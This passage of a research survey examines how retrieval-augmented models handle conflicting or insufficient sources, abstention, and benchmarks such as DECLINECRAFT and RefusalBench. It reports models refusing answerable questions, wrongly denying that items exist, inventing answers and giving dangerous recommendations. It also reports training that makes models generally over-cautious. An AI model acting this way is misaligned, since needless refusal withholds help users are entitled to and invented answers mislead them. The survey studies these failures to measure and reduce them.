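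A scoring method can encourage false balance too. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues split a reply into individual claims and compare each one with every document. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, the claim's score is

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}.$$

The paper averages this score over all the claims, and lower is better. It acknowledges as a limitation that a conspiracy website counts as much as a reference work. A true claim can therefore score badly because unreliable pages contradict it.

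Models were also told about the conflicts the method had found and asked to answer again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 84.85% to 88.96%. But one model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling gum, not chewing it, and then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal.

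The method may penalise replies that meet Wang and colleagues' requirements. It can split "One passage gives $3,818.1 million and another gives $3,918.1 million" into two claims, each of which a document contradicts. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect this is one reason detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims barely improved scores in their tests. Qwen3-32B's score got slightly worse.

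The CONFLICTS types address much of the objection about false balance, because they reserve a neutral summary for contested topics and require a direct answer when one source is merely old or wrong. But this only works if someone can tell a contested claim from a false one. The prompt that Cattan and colleagues used to predict types gives the capital of Israel as an example of misinformation, with Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the incorrect one. Israel names Jerusalem as its capital, but many countries don't recognise it as the capital, so another annotator might have chosen "conflicting opinions".

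If the model treats a real dispute as misinformation, it hides a legitimate view. Khatri and colleagues warn that cheap classifiers could be misused to suppress minority viewpoints in this way. The model can also err by treating misinformation as a real dispute, which creates false balance.

When the type of disagreement is uncertain, the model can still give an answer and explain why it prefers one source. For example, it could reply, "A. O. Smith's results release gives 2024 sales as $3,818.1 million. Another page gives $3,918.1 million, which doesn't match the release." For misinformation, CONFLICTS requires the model only to ignore the false source, but mentioning the other figure is worthwhile if an investor may act on the answer.

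Mentioning a conflict also doesn't ensure the model will act on it sensibly. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, ran conversations about health, finance and other high-stakes subjects in which some of the retrieved documents were misleading. The model had to reconcile the conflicting evidence and then make a recommendation. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions in 51% of cases, the highest rate of the four main models, but also had the highest rate of dangerous recommendations, at 67%. Mistral-7B had the lowest rates of both, at 12% and 18% respectively.

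The automated judges in this study agreed poorly with human judges and greatly overstated the danger, so the percentages are unreliable. A smaller sample graded by people supported the main finding that acknowledging a contradiction didn't make the model's recommendation safer. Testers should therefore grade what the model recommends as well as whether it reports the disagreement.

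## When should the model say it does not know, and what counts as saying so?

A model should abstain when its own knowledge and the retrieved text together don't give it the answer. This happens often. Sun and colleagues retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and checked which questions Llama 2 7B could answer without the passages. For 1,241 questions, about a third, neither the passages nor the model had the answer.

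The question about copper horse armour in DECLINECRAFT, the Minecraft benchmark, shows how abstaining can go wrong. The answer is four points, but the retriever's March 2025 copy of the wiki predates the item and covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. A model in this position could reply in at least five ways:

| Kind of reply | Example | Is it an abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| The text lacks the answer | "These pages don't cover copper horse armour." | Only if the model doesn't know the answer either |
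| The model doesn't know | "I don't know, and these pages don't cover it." | Yes |
| Hedged guess | "Probably 4, if copper falls between leather and iron." | No |
| Premise denial | "Copper horse armour isn't in the game." | No |
| Confident invention | "It provides 8 armour points." | No |

Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without retrieved text, but abstained when given the wiki pages. Gemma 4 31B also abstained, adding that it would need to know whether the item existed. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning turned on, replied that the armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. It then gave the figure for golden armour.

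"The text lacks the answer" is a complete reply under the context-only rule, which bars the model from using its memory, but it is incomplete under the combined-knowledge rule, which allows it. A model that has memorized A. O. Smith's 2024 sales could correctly reply that the trimmed passage doesn't give them and still fail to provide the figure.

Benchmarks often blur this difference. DECLINECRAFT lets models use their own knowledge, but the refusal it prescribes mentions only the provided context. Sun and colleagues use a clearer refusal, in which the model says the question is beyond both its own knowledge and the references. The user then knows there is no point in asking the model to answer from memory.

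Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged guess counts as abstaining. Under the scoring instructions for DECLINECRAFT, a reply that offers a similar item's value as the likely answer counts as an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention more broadly, to include replies that express uncertainty or give partial information without committing to an answer. Abstention rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable. A program that copies only the number from a reply also drops the hedge, as it would an attribution.

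### Missing from the sources or missing from the world?

Qwen's claim about copper horse armour would have been true in March 2025. But the user might be asking later, and the model had no information about what the game's developers had added since then. The wiki pages showed only the kinds of armour that existed when their editors wrote them.

The same mistake could do damage outside a game. Suppose a user asks about a division that A. O. Smith opened last month, and the retriever returns only older filings. If the model says the division doesn't exist, the user may assume they were mistaken and stop looking. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro add that a person who asks about something new often knows that it exists, but an AI agent that receives the reply may not notice that the denial is baseless.

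Some denials are justified. For example, Xie and colleagues ask how many eggs tigers lay, and a good reply would point out that they don't lay any. A complete list can also justify a denial if it is current enough for the question. If the user had asked about the game as of March 2025, the old copy of the wiki would have been good evidence. Otherwise the model could reply that its pages list four kinds of horse armour, none of them copper, but may be out of date.

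### When does a text hold enough to answer?

In RARE's table, the text either contains the answer or lacks it. Joren and colleagues use a more careful test. They call a text sufficient for a question if a reader could construct a plausible answer from it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

The reader may combine facts but may not invent a connection between them. A text stating that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born, unless it also states that all her children were born there. A text can also be insufficient because it is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille does.

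This test catches cases that a search for the answer's exact words would miss. For instance, if a tester deletes only the 2024 total from the A. O. Smith passage, the passage is still sufficient because a reader can recover the total by subtraction. On human-labelled cases, searching for the reference answer gave the right label 80.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the best language model.

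A sufficiency check can show that the retrieved text supports an answer, but not that the answer is true. The forged A. O. Smith passage, for example, is sufficient because it states a plausible sales figure. Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency this way so that a system could apply the test while running, when nobody has given it the right answer.

The study also exposes a gap in RARE's rule. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model might fail to answer closed-book because it can't recall the film's cast, but give the correct role once the text supplies the names. Neither the text nor the model's memory is sufficient alone, so RARE would require the model to abstain and would mark the correct answer as a failure. The rule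 should require abstention only when the two are insufficient together, which is how Joren and colleagues state their ideal.

For the same reason, they advise against making a system abstain whenever the text is insufficient, which would discard many correct answers. They trained a simple classifier to predict errors from whether the text was sufficient and how confident the model was. A developer can then choose the predicted risk at which the system abstains, setting it lower for medicine than for creative writing. At the strictest settings, using both signals instead of confidence alone raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B's answers on HotpotQA by more than 10%. It made no difference for the same model on Musique, a harder set of multi-step questions.

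### Questions about facts newer than the sources

DECLINECRAFT, released in October 2026, contains 700 questions whose answers are in the copy of the wiki that the retriever searches, and 300 about later additions to the game. A language model checked that this copy supported each of the 700 answers and none of the 300, and the researchers then reviewed the 300 themselves.

Each question opens with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse towards a fence. The scene makes the test harder because it draws the search towards familiar pages that lack the new fact. When the researchers removed the scenes, the average rate of correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

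GPT-OSS 120B is the leakage audit's baseline for lucky guesses because its training data ends in June 2024. Without retrieval, it scored 19.8% on the 300 questions, presumably by applying the game's older rules to new items. No other model scored higher, so the audit found no sign that any of them had learned the answers.

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered with no retrieval, with five passages from a single search, and with up to two more rounds of searching if the model judged the passages insufficient. Another model sorted the replies into abstentions, premise denials and answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled replies.

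| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One search | Further rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it in none. Allowing further rounds of search then lowered the rate in 30 configurations and raised it in none, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely improved.

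Extra searches can mislead a model. One question asks for the distinct types of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that has twelve types and that the developers added after the cut-off. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, the model abstained. After more searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and replied that the Magma Cube is sometimes called the Sulfur Cube and comes in three sizes.

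The extra text may partly explain why models correctly abstain less often, regardless of who chose the search terms. Across 11 models, the average rate of correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages from a single search, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with further rounds of searching. The prompt may also contribute, because between rounds it instructs the model to judge whether the passages are sufficient and what else to search for, but never whether the search is worth continuing.

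More sophisticated retrieval didn't help either. Rewriting the query and reranking the results lowered the average for 12 models from 54.7% to 49.8%, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant. Passages that match the question more closely are more useful if they contain the answer, but they may also be more likely to mislead the model if they don't.

A model can abstain on most unanswerable questions and still attempt most answerable ones. With one search and no reasoning, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next abstained on only 13.0% of the unanswerable questions. Larger models were more accurate on the answerable questions, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

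### How the counting rule changes the findings

Without retrieval, turning on reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. The fall was significant for eight of the 13 models, and none improved significantly. Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials, with 372 replies changing from abstention to denial and only 51 changing the other way. A model that reasons about an unfamiliar item may go through the items it can recall, fail to find this one, and conclude that it doesn't exist.

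With one search, reasoning made little difference to correct abstention on average, because it raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro also recalculated their results with premise denials counted as abstentions, as some benchmarks of false premises do:

| Finding | Denials count as failures | Denials count as abstentions |
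|---|---|---|
| One search, compared with none | Higher in 38 of 40 | Higher in 32 of 40 |
| Further rounds, compared with one search | Lower in 30 of 40 | Lower in 22 of 40 |
| Reasoning, without retrieval | Lower for 8 of 13 models, higher for none | Lower for 3, higher for 5 |
| Newer models | No significant trend | Higher rates |
| Command A, one search | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 models, one search | 35.1% | 73.9% |

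The findings about retrieval hold under both rules, but those about reasoning and release date do not. Under the looser rule, newer models appear to have become better at detecting when they lack information, when many of them have only become more likely to answer that unfamiliar things don't exist. The stricter rule is therefore better for questions about a changing world.

The test may still overstate how persistent the denials are. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, and the researchers haven't tested whether such a warning would help. Developers usually know how old their documents are, so they could put the date in the prompt.

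### Does searching make models more or less willing to abstain?

Xie and colleagues found that search made models less likely to abstain when they should, a result that seems to contradict DECLINECRAFT. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

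Much of the second change comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Accuracy, by contrast, rose for all nine models.

The type of question probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. Xie and colleagues used unanswerable questions that involve unknown facts (who won the 2030 World Cup), false premises, or ambiguous wording ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). A model can often spot these problems from the question alone, so a search mostly adds distractions. But the question about copper horse armour looks ordinary, and the best clue that something is missing is a set of pages that cover every kind of horse armour except copper.

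The two studies' findings on repeated searching agree. When Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but its correct abstention rate kept falling.

They also sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions by whether each seemed to support an answer or indicated that there wasn't one. The six models they examined abstained correctly 89–99% of the time when every document indicated that there was no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when every document seemed to support one. Some of this gap may come from the questions, since a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise and likely to have pages that describe it as unsolved. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13–22% of the search results, because people mostly write about what they know.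 Adding ten artificial ones per question to the collection raised correct abstention by only 3.6 percentage points.

Changing the prompt worked better. Telling the models that they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question was answerable raised correct abstention by 10 to 13 points on average and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, although the earlier questions had no bearing on whether the new one had an answer.

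### Refusing too often

A model can also refuse when the answer is in its context. One answerable question in DECLINECRAFT asks which creature would frighten off a cave spider. The top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Of the 40 main configurations, this one had the highest rate of correct abstention after a single search (87.7%), but it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions.

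Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, test both kinds of error by damaging questions and passages in six ways. Applied to the running example, the defects might look like this:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question is about "Smith", and the text covers both A. O. Smith and Smith & Wesson |
| Contradiction | The passage gives two different sales totals for 2024 |
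| Missing information | The sentence with the total is gone |
| False premise | The question is about a division that the passage rules out |
| Wrong level of detail | The question is about sales in Ohio, and the passage gives only the company's total |
| Not a factual question | The question is which water heater looks nicest, and the passage gives only their sizes |

Each defect comes in three strengths. A model should refuse at the medium and high strengths, but it should still answer when the defect is mild, because a careful reader can resolve it. For instance, a passage that gives A. O. Smith's 2024 sales as $3,818.1 million in one place and "about $3.8 billion" in another has only a mild inconsistency. Without mild defects, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every damaged question.

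The researchers started from 100 Natural Questions items with one passage each and 100 items from another dataset with ten passages each. The leading models had answered all of these well. Four language models then created the defects, and a case entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample of the single-passage cases and 88.3% of the ten-passage ones.

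The table shows how often some of the study's leading models refused when they should have answered and answered when they should have refused.

| Model | Wrongly refused, one passage | Wrongly answered, one passage | Wrongly refused, ten passages | Wrongly answered, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 89.1% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 53.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2% | 10.9% | 26.4% | 47.0% |
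| Nova Premier | 29.3% | 15.7% | 20.7% | 53.7% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 32.9% | 47.9% |

Among these models, all from 2025 or earlier, those that rarely answered badly damaged questions tended to refuse many mildly damaged ones. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The wrongful refusals all come from mildly damaged questions, so they don't measure how often a model would refuse an ordinary one. GPT-4o's 62.8% shows only that small defects too easily cause it to refuse. It is also sometimes debatable which defects are harmless. A cautious financial assistant might reasonably point out a small discrepancy in a sales figure even if a tester considers the discrepancy harmless, but it should still give the figure.

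Muhamed and colleagues also score whether a refusal gives the right reason. The best results were 73.0% with one passage and 47.4% with ten. The problem models most often failed to recognise was a passage with the wrong level of detail, which they usually labelled as missing information. That label is hardly wrong, since a passage without a figure for Ohio is missing the information. The score helps show what a model noticed, but this confusion would matter little to a user.

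RefusalBench tests abstention under the context-only rule, because its prompt tells models to answer only from the context. Many of its single-passage questions are ones a model might answer from memory, and a correct answer would still count as a failure to refuse.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro tried the RefusalBench prompt, which restricts models to the given context, on a sample of their own questions with one retrieved passage each. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions and 33–78% of the answerable ones. Under a prompt that let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage their answer was based on, so many of the refusals under the RefusalBench prompt were simply following its instructions. A high abstention rate under a context-only prompt therefore doesn't show that a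 model can identify the limits of its own knowledge.

### Should a correct guess pass?

Suppose a model has no information about copper horse armour, assumes that copper falls between leather and iron, and answers "4 points". The answer is right, but neither source supports it.

Sun and colleagues treat a correct answer as a failure when neither source can answer the question. In their training pairs for such questions, "I don't know" is the preferred reply, and the correct answer is among the rejected ones. They argue that accepting correct answers without evidence may encourage speculation. DECLINECRAFT likewise counts any answer to its 300 unanswerable questions as a failure to abstain.

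The results for GPT-OSS 120B support this position. Without retrieval, it answered nearly all of the 300 questions and was right about 20% of the time, and a user couldn't have told the right answers from the wrong ones. If a benchmark rewarded correct answers and didn't penalize wrong ones, this model would score about 20% and one that always abstained would score zero.

But a tester can discourage guessing without failing the correct guesses. With a penalty of 1 for errors, as in the earlier decision rule, GPT-OSS 120B would average about −0.6 per answer:

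$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6.$$

A model that can only guess would do better to abstain, even with full credit for every lucky answer. The same scoring would reward a model that could infer the answer reliably, provided its chance of being right exceeded the threshold set by the penalty for wrong answers.

The label "neither source holds the answer" can also be wrong. Calderon and colleagues found that a model may recall a fact in one wording but not another, or only after reading related text. The question about *Claudine's Return* shows that two incomplete sources can together supply an answer. In each case, a strict rule would penalize the model for a correct answer that the tester's check had failed to find. This is less of a problem for DECLINECRAFT, where the dates make it very unlikely that the models were trained on the answers.

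The hardest questions are those the model can answer only by inference, such as whether copper tools accept the same enchantment as iron ones. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro want the model to abstain because its sources don't establish that the rule for iron also applies to copper. But a player would probably find it helpful to learn that iron tools accept the enchantment.

Whether a correct guess should pass depends on what the score is for. If the score measures whether a model recognises gaps in its knowledge, a lucky guess should fail. If it measures how much users gain or lose, a correct answer should get credit and a wrong one should be penalised. A tester can support both uses by recording correct but unsupported answers separately from false ones. Asking each question several times also helps, because a random guess at a number will usually change, although a guess that follows from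 an assumption, such as 4 points for copper, may stay the same.

The model can also separate what it knows from what it infers. It could reply, "I have no information on copper tools. Iron tools accept this enchantment, but I can't confirm that copper ones do." With this reply, the model admits the gap and gives the player something to test in the game.

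## What does the target reward when it is used for scoring and training?

A benchmark averages its verdicts into a score, so the score depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. For Divide-Then-Align, their method of training models to abstain, Sun and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by whether the model could answer them closed-book and whether the three retrieved passages held the answer. These are the counts for Llama 2 7B:

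| Dataset | Both | Memory only | Text only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 204 | 40 | 2,125 | 1,241 |
| TriviaQA | 2,225 | 1,109 | 4,391 | 3,588 |
| WebQuestions | 202 | 76 | 882 | 872 |

The combined-knowledge rule requires a correct answer in the first three groups and an abstention in the last. If every question counts equally, some very simple strategies do well:

| Strategy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
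|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 34.4% | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Answer every answerable question correctly, never abstain | 65.6% | 68.3% | 57.1% |
| Follow the context-only rule perfectly | 98.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% |

A perfect context-only model fails only the memory-only questions. Natural Questions has only 40 of these among its 3,610 questions, so a model that never uses its memory gets almost full marks under a rule that requires memory use. TriviaQA separates the two rules better because its memory-only group is larger.

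The separation also depends on the model. Llama 2 13B can answer more questions from memory, and its 1,978 memory-only questions on TriviaQA lower the score of a perfect context-only model to 82.2%. The closed-book threshold also affects the separation. Sun and colleagues set it at 1.0, which apparently means that all ten sampled answers had to be right. A looser threshold would move some questions from "neither" to "memory only", so the context-only model would fail more questions.

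### Reporting each group separately

Sun and colleagues report nine metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers and justified abstentions, out of all questions |
| Answer recall | Correct answers, out of all answerable questions |
| Answer precision | Correct answers, out of all attempted answers |
| Answer F1 | Harmonic mean of answer recall and precision |
| Denoise rate | Correct answers, out of memory-only questions |
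| Context utilization rate | Correct answers, out of text-only questions |
| Abstention recall | Abstentions, out of questions in the "neither" group |
| Abstention precision | Justified abstentions, out of all abstentions |
| Abstention F1 | Harmonic mean of abstention recall and precision |

The denoise rate exposes the context-only model at once. Its accuracy on Natural Questions is 98.9%, but its denoise rate is zero.

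Abstention F1 is easier to misread, because a good score means little unless the model also answers well. On Natural Questions, a model that always abstains has 100% recall and 34.4% precision, for an F1 of about 51%. In the main comparison for the 7B model, the best of four add-on methods for detecting doubtful answers reached only 36.6%, on a test with a similar share of unanswerable questions.

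Small groups give imprecise results. If a model's true denoise rate is 50%, its measured rate on 40 questions could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. A tester should publish how many questions each group has, and add more memory-only questions if the test is meant to distinguish the two rules.

### Choosing the weights

A single score is still useful for ranking models. If $s_g$ is the share of questions in group $g$ that a model passes, and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1, the score is

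$$\sum_g w_g\, s_g.$$

Ordinary accuracy weights each group by its share of the test. If every group has a weight of one quarter, a perfect context-only model scores 75% instead of 98.9%. Equal weights make the groups easier to tell apart, but on Natural Questions they would make one memory-only question count as much as 53 text-only ones.

The choice can reverse a ranking of models. *GRACE*, which trains models either to answer with evidence or to warn that the text is insufficient, tests models on 1,451 questions about scientific papers. The retriever found the evidence for 1,200 of them. The models tested included an 8-billion-parameter version of Trust-Align, Song and colleagues' method for training models to refuse when the documents are insufficient, and ARENA, whose training reward did not account for missing evidence.

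| | Trust-Align 8B | ARENA 8B | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the evidence was present | 9.7% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Correct when it was missing | 97.6% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 24.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| Average of the two groups | 53.6% | 34.8% | 50.0% |

ARENA has more than twice Trust-Align's accuracy, but Trust-Align scores higher if the two groups count equally. At the rates in the table, ARENA is the better choice if the retriever misses the evidence for fewer than about 38% of questions. A developer can estimate that share from a sample of real users' questions. Without that estimate, there is no good reason to prefer either ranking.

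Frequency isn't the only consideration, because some failures do more harm than others. RARE, like ordinary accuracy, gives the same zero to a needless "no such info" and to a false sales figure. The decision rule from earlier separates them by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for an error. On Natural Questions, a model that answers every answerable question correctly but never abstains then averages

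$$0.656 - 0.344L,$$

which is 0.31 with a penalty of 1 and −0.38 with a penalty of 3. Always abstaining scores zero instead of 34.4%, so a model can no longer earn points just by refusing. It also means that a justified abstention earns nothing. The tester should therefore publish the abstention rates alongside this score.

### Divide-Then-Align

A target can also supply training examples. Sun and colleagues paired preferred and rejected replies for each group and trained the models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

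| Group | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Memory only | Correct answer | A wrong answer the model gave after reading the unhelpful text; "I don't know" |
| Text only | Correct answer | A wrong answer the model gave despite the text; a wrong answer it gave without the text; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers the model gave with and without the text; the correct answer |

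If a model doesn't know A. O. Smith's 2024 sales and receives the passage with the sales sentence removed, the training pairs teach it to prefer "I don't know" to the 2023 total ($3,852.8 million) and even to the correct 2024 figure.

The training minimises a sum of three losses. Let $\ell(y)$ be the log-probability that the model gives to reply $y$, with $y_c$ for the preferred reply and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The first loss is

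$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\left(\tau\left[\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is a constant. This loss falls as the gap between the two replies widens. But the gap can widen because the rejected reply becomes less likely, even if the preferred one doesn't become any more likely. Sun and colleagues saw this happen, so they added a second loss that directly rewards the preferred reply:

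$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}} = -\ell(y_c).$$

For the third loss, a small added layer predicts which of the four groups the question belongs to. If $p(g)$ is the probability it gives to the true group, the loss is $-\log p(g)$. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}},$$

with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

Sun and colleagues started from three models that other researchers had trained to use retrieved text well. Two of them, RAAT and Ret-Robust, were trained specifically to resist noisy text, and they never abstained on the 3,000 test questions from all three datasets. The third, ChatQA, abstained on 10.2% of the questions in the "neither" group.

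| Model | Accuracy | Answer recall | Denoise rate | Context utilization | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT (7B) | 46.2% | 70.2% | 76.3% | 61.7% | 0% |
| After Divide-Then-Align | 64.1% | 63.7% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 65.0% |
| Ret-Robust (13B) | 51.6% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 44.5% | 0% |
| After Divide-Then-Align | 64.8% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| ChatQA (8B) | 46.1% | 60.9% | 54.5% | 46.8% | 10.2% |
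| After Divide-Then-Align | 65.5% | 64.5% | 62.8% | 48.9% | 67.9% |

Accuracy rose to between 64% and 66% in every case. For the first two models, all of the gain came from abstaining, and they answered fewer questions correctly than before. ChatQA improved at both abstaining and answering correctly.

### What the models lost in answering

The published rates for RAAT make it possible to work out what happened to an average set of 100 questions, about 34 of which neither source could answer:

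| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46 | 42 |
| Justified abstention | 0 | 22 |
| Needless abstention | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong answer | 54 | 22 |

The 14 needless abstentions amount to a fifth of the answerable questions, but correct answers fell by only four, so on balance about ten of these abstentions replaced wrong answers. Accuracy does not reflect this improvement. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the total score over the 100 questions rises from −8 to +20. But only 65.5% of the trained model's attempted answers are correct, so with a penalty above about 1.9, even this model would score lower than one that always abstains.

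The gain in accuracy also depends on how often neither source has the answer. If the rates within each part of the test stayed the same, the trained model would be less accurate than the original whenever fewer than about 9% of questions were unanswerable, so a company with a very good document collection could make its model less accurate by training it this way.

Sun and colleagues repeated the 7B training with parts removed, which shows where the losses came from:

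| Training | Accuracy | Answer recall | Denoise rate | Context utilization | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.1% | 63.7% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 65.0% |
| Without the "neither" group | 48.2% | 73.3% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Without the memory-only group | 61.7% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 44.5% | 77.7% |
| Without wrong answers among the rejected replies | 58.2% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 59.4% | 38.5% |
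| Without the preference loss | 52.4% | 38.8% | 52.1% | 28.7% | 78.6% |
| Without the second loss | 37.1% | 54.6% | 58.9% | 45.2% | 3.5% |

The second row is the best measure of how much accuracy the model lost by being trained to abstain. When training left out the questions that neither source could answer, the model answered 73.3% of the answerable ones correctly, against 63.7% with the complete method. The complete method was less accurate both where the model had to use its memory and where it had to read the text. Removing the preference loss had the opposite effect, making the model abstain far too readily. Dropping the group-prediction loss lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

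The share of "I don't know" examples in training acts as another set of weights. In most tuning experiments it was 70%, about twice the share of unanswerable questions in the test. As Sun and colleagues raised the training share, both the denoise rate and the context utilization rate fell steadily.

They also trained a model on something close to the context-only rule, preferring the correct answer if the text contained it and "I don't know" otherwise. Its denoise rate fell to 43.4%, as expected. But its context utilization also fell, to 41.7%, although both rules require an answer when the text contains one. The training seems to have made the model more cautious in general, even on questions where the two rules agree.

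The tendency to abstain carried over to new material. On HotpotQA, the model trained on the original three datasets abstained on 76.7% of the unanswerable questions, but its answer recall was only 30.4%, compared with 44.3% for RAAT. Training on HotpotQA itself raised recall to 52.0%. On biomedical questions, training on the original three datasets raised accuracy from 46.8% to 56.6% but lowered recall from 72.6% to 59.1%.

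The best result was on false text. Sun and colleagues treated passages with altered facts as unhelpful and the originals as helpful, then trained on 4,500 examples and tested on another 1,500. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 81.2%, and recall also improved. But both sets came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned to recognise how that benchmark alters its passages, and it might not do as well on a carefully forged company report.

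### Separate estimates for memory and text

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step method that keeps the four groups and the preference pairs but makes some pairs count more than others.

First, the model processes the question twice, once with the retrieved text and once without. After each pass, a small added layer, called a head, assigns each of the four groups a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$.

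Second, each head's evidence becomes a set of beliefs and an uncertainty:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{4}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{4} (e_k + 1).$$

The four beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, and a head with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. This scheme can therefore distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. In an ordinary classifier, equal probabilities could mean either, because the classifier has to divide all its probability among the groups.

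Third, the method adds up the beliefs for the two groups in which the text holds the answer, which gives $m(\mathcal{S})$ for "supported", and for the other two, which gives $m(\mathcal{U})$ for "unsupported". The conflict score is

$$\kappa = m^{\text{mem}}(\mathcal{S})\, m^{\text{text}}(\mathcal{U}) + m^{\text{mem}}(\mathcal{U})\, m^{\text{text}}(\mathcal{S}).$$

Suppose the head that sees the text has 12 units of evidence, all for "supported". Its $S$ is 16, its belief is 0.75 and its uncertainty is 0.25. The head that doesn't see the text has 8 units, all for "unsupported", so its belief is 8/12, or about 0.67. The conflict score is $0.67 \times 0.75 = 0.5$.

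Fourth, the score increases the weight of that example's preference loss to

$$w = 1 + \gamma\, \kappa\, (1 - u^{\text{text}}),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the sensitivity to conflict, which Shin and colleagues set to 1. In the example the weight is 1.375. If the head with the text had only one unit of evidence, the weight would be about 1.03. The model therefore learns most from cases where the two heads disagree and the one that has seen the text is confident. The total loss also rewards the preferred reply directly, as Divide-Then-Align does, and trains both heads to put their evidence on the correct group.

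The name "conflict score" is a little misleading, because the formula never compares the remembered answer with the one in the passage. Both heads learn to predict the same group label, and "supported" means that the text holds the answer, so the head without the text estimates whether the retriever will succeed. If a forged A. O. Smith passage looked genuine, both heads could have strong evidence for "supported" and $\kappa$ would be close to zero, even though the model remembered a different sales figure.

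Shin and colleagues compared the method with Divide-Then-Align on 3,000 questions from the same three datasets. Their overall F1 is the harmonic mean of answer F1 and abstention F1, so one baseline that abstained on nearly everything had an overall F1 of only 5.4%, despite an abstention F1 of 45.3%.

| Model and method | Answer recall | Answer precision | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Overall F1 |
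|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Divide-Then-Align | 43.6% | 41.0% | 47.6% | 56.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 62.2% | 53.2% | 40.8% | 71.5% | 54.5% |
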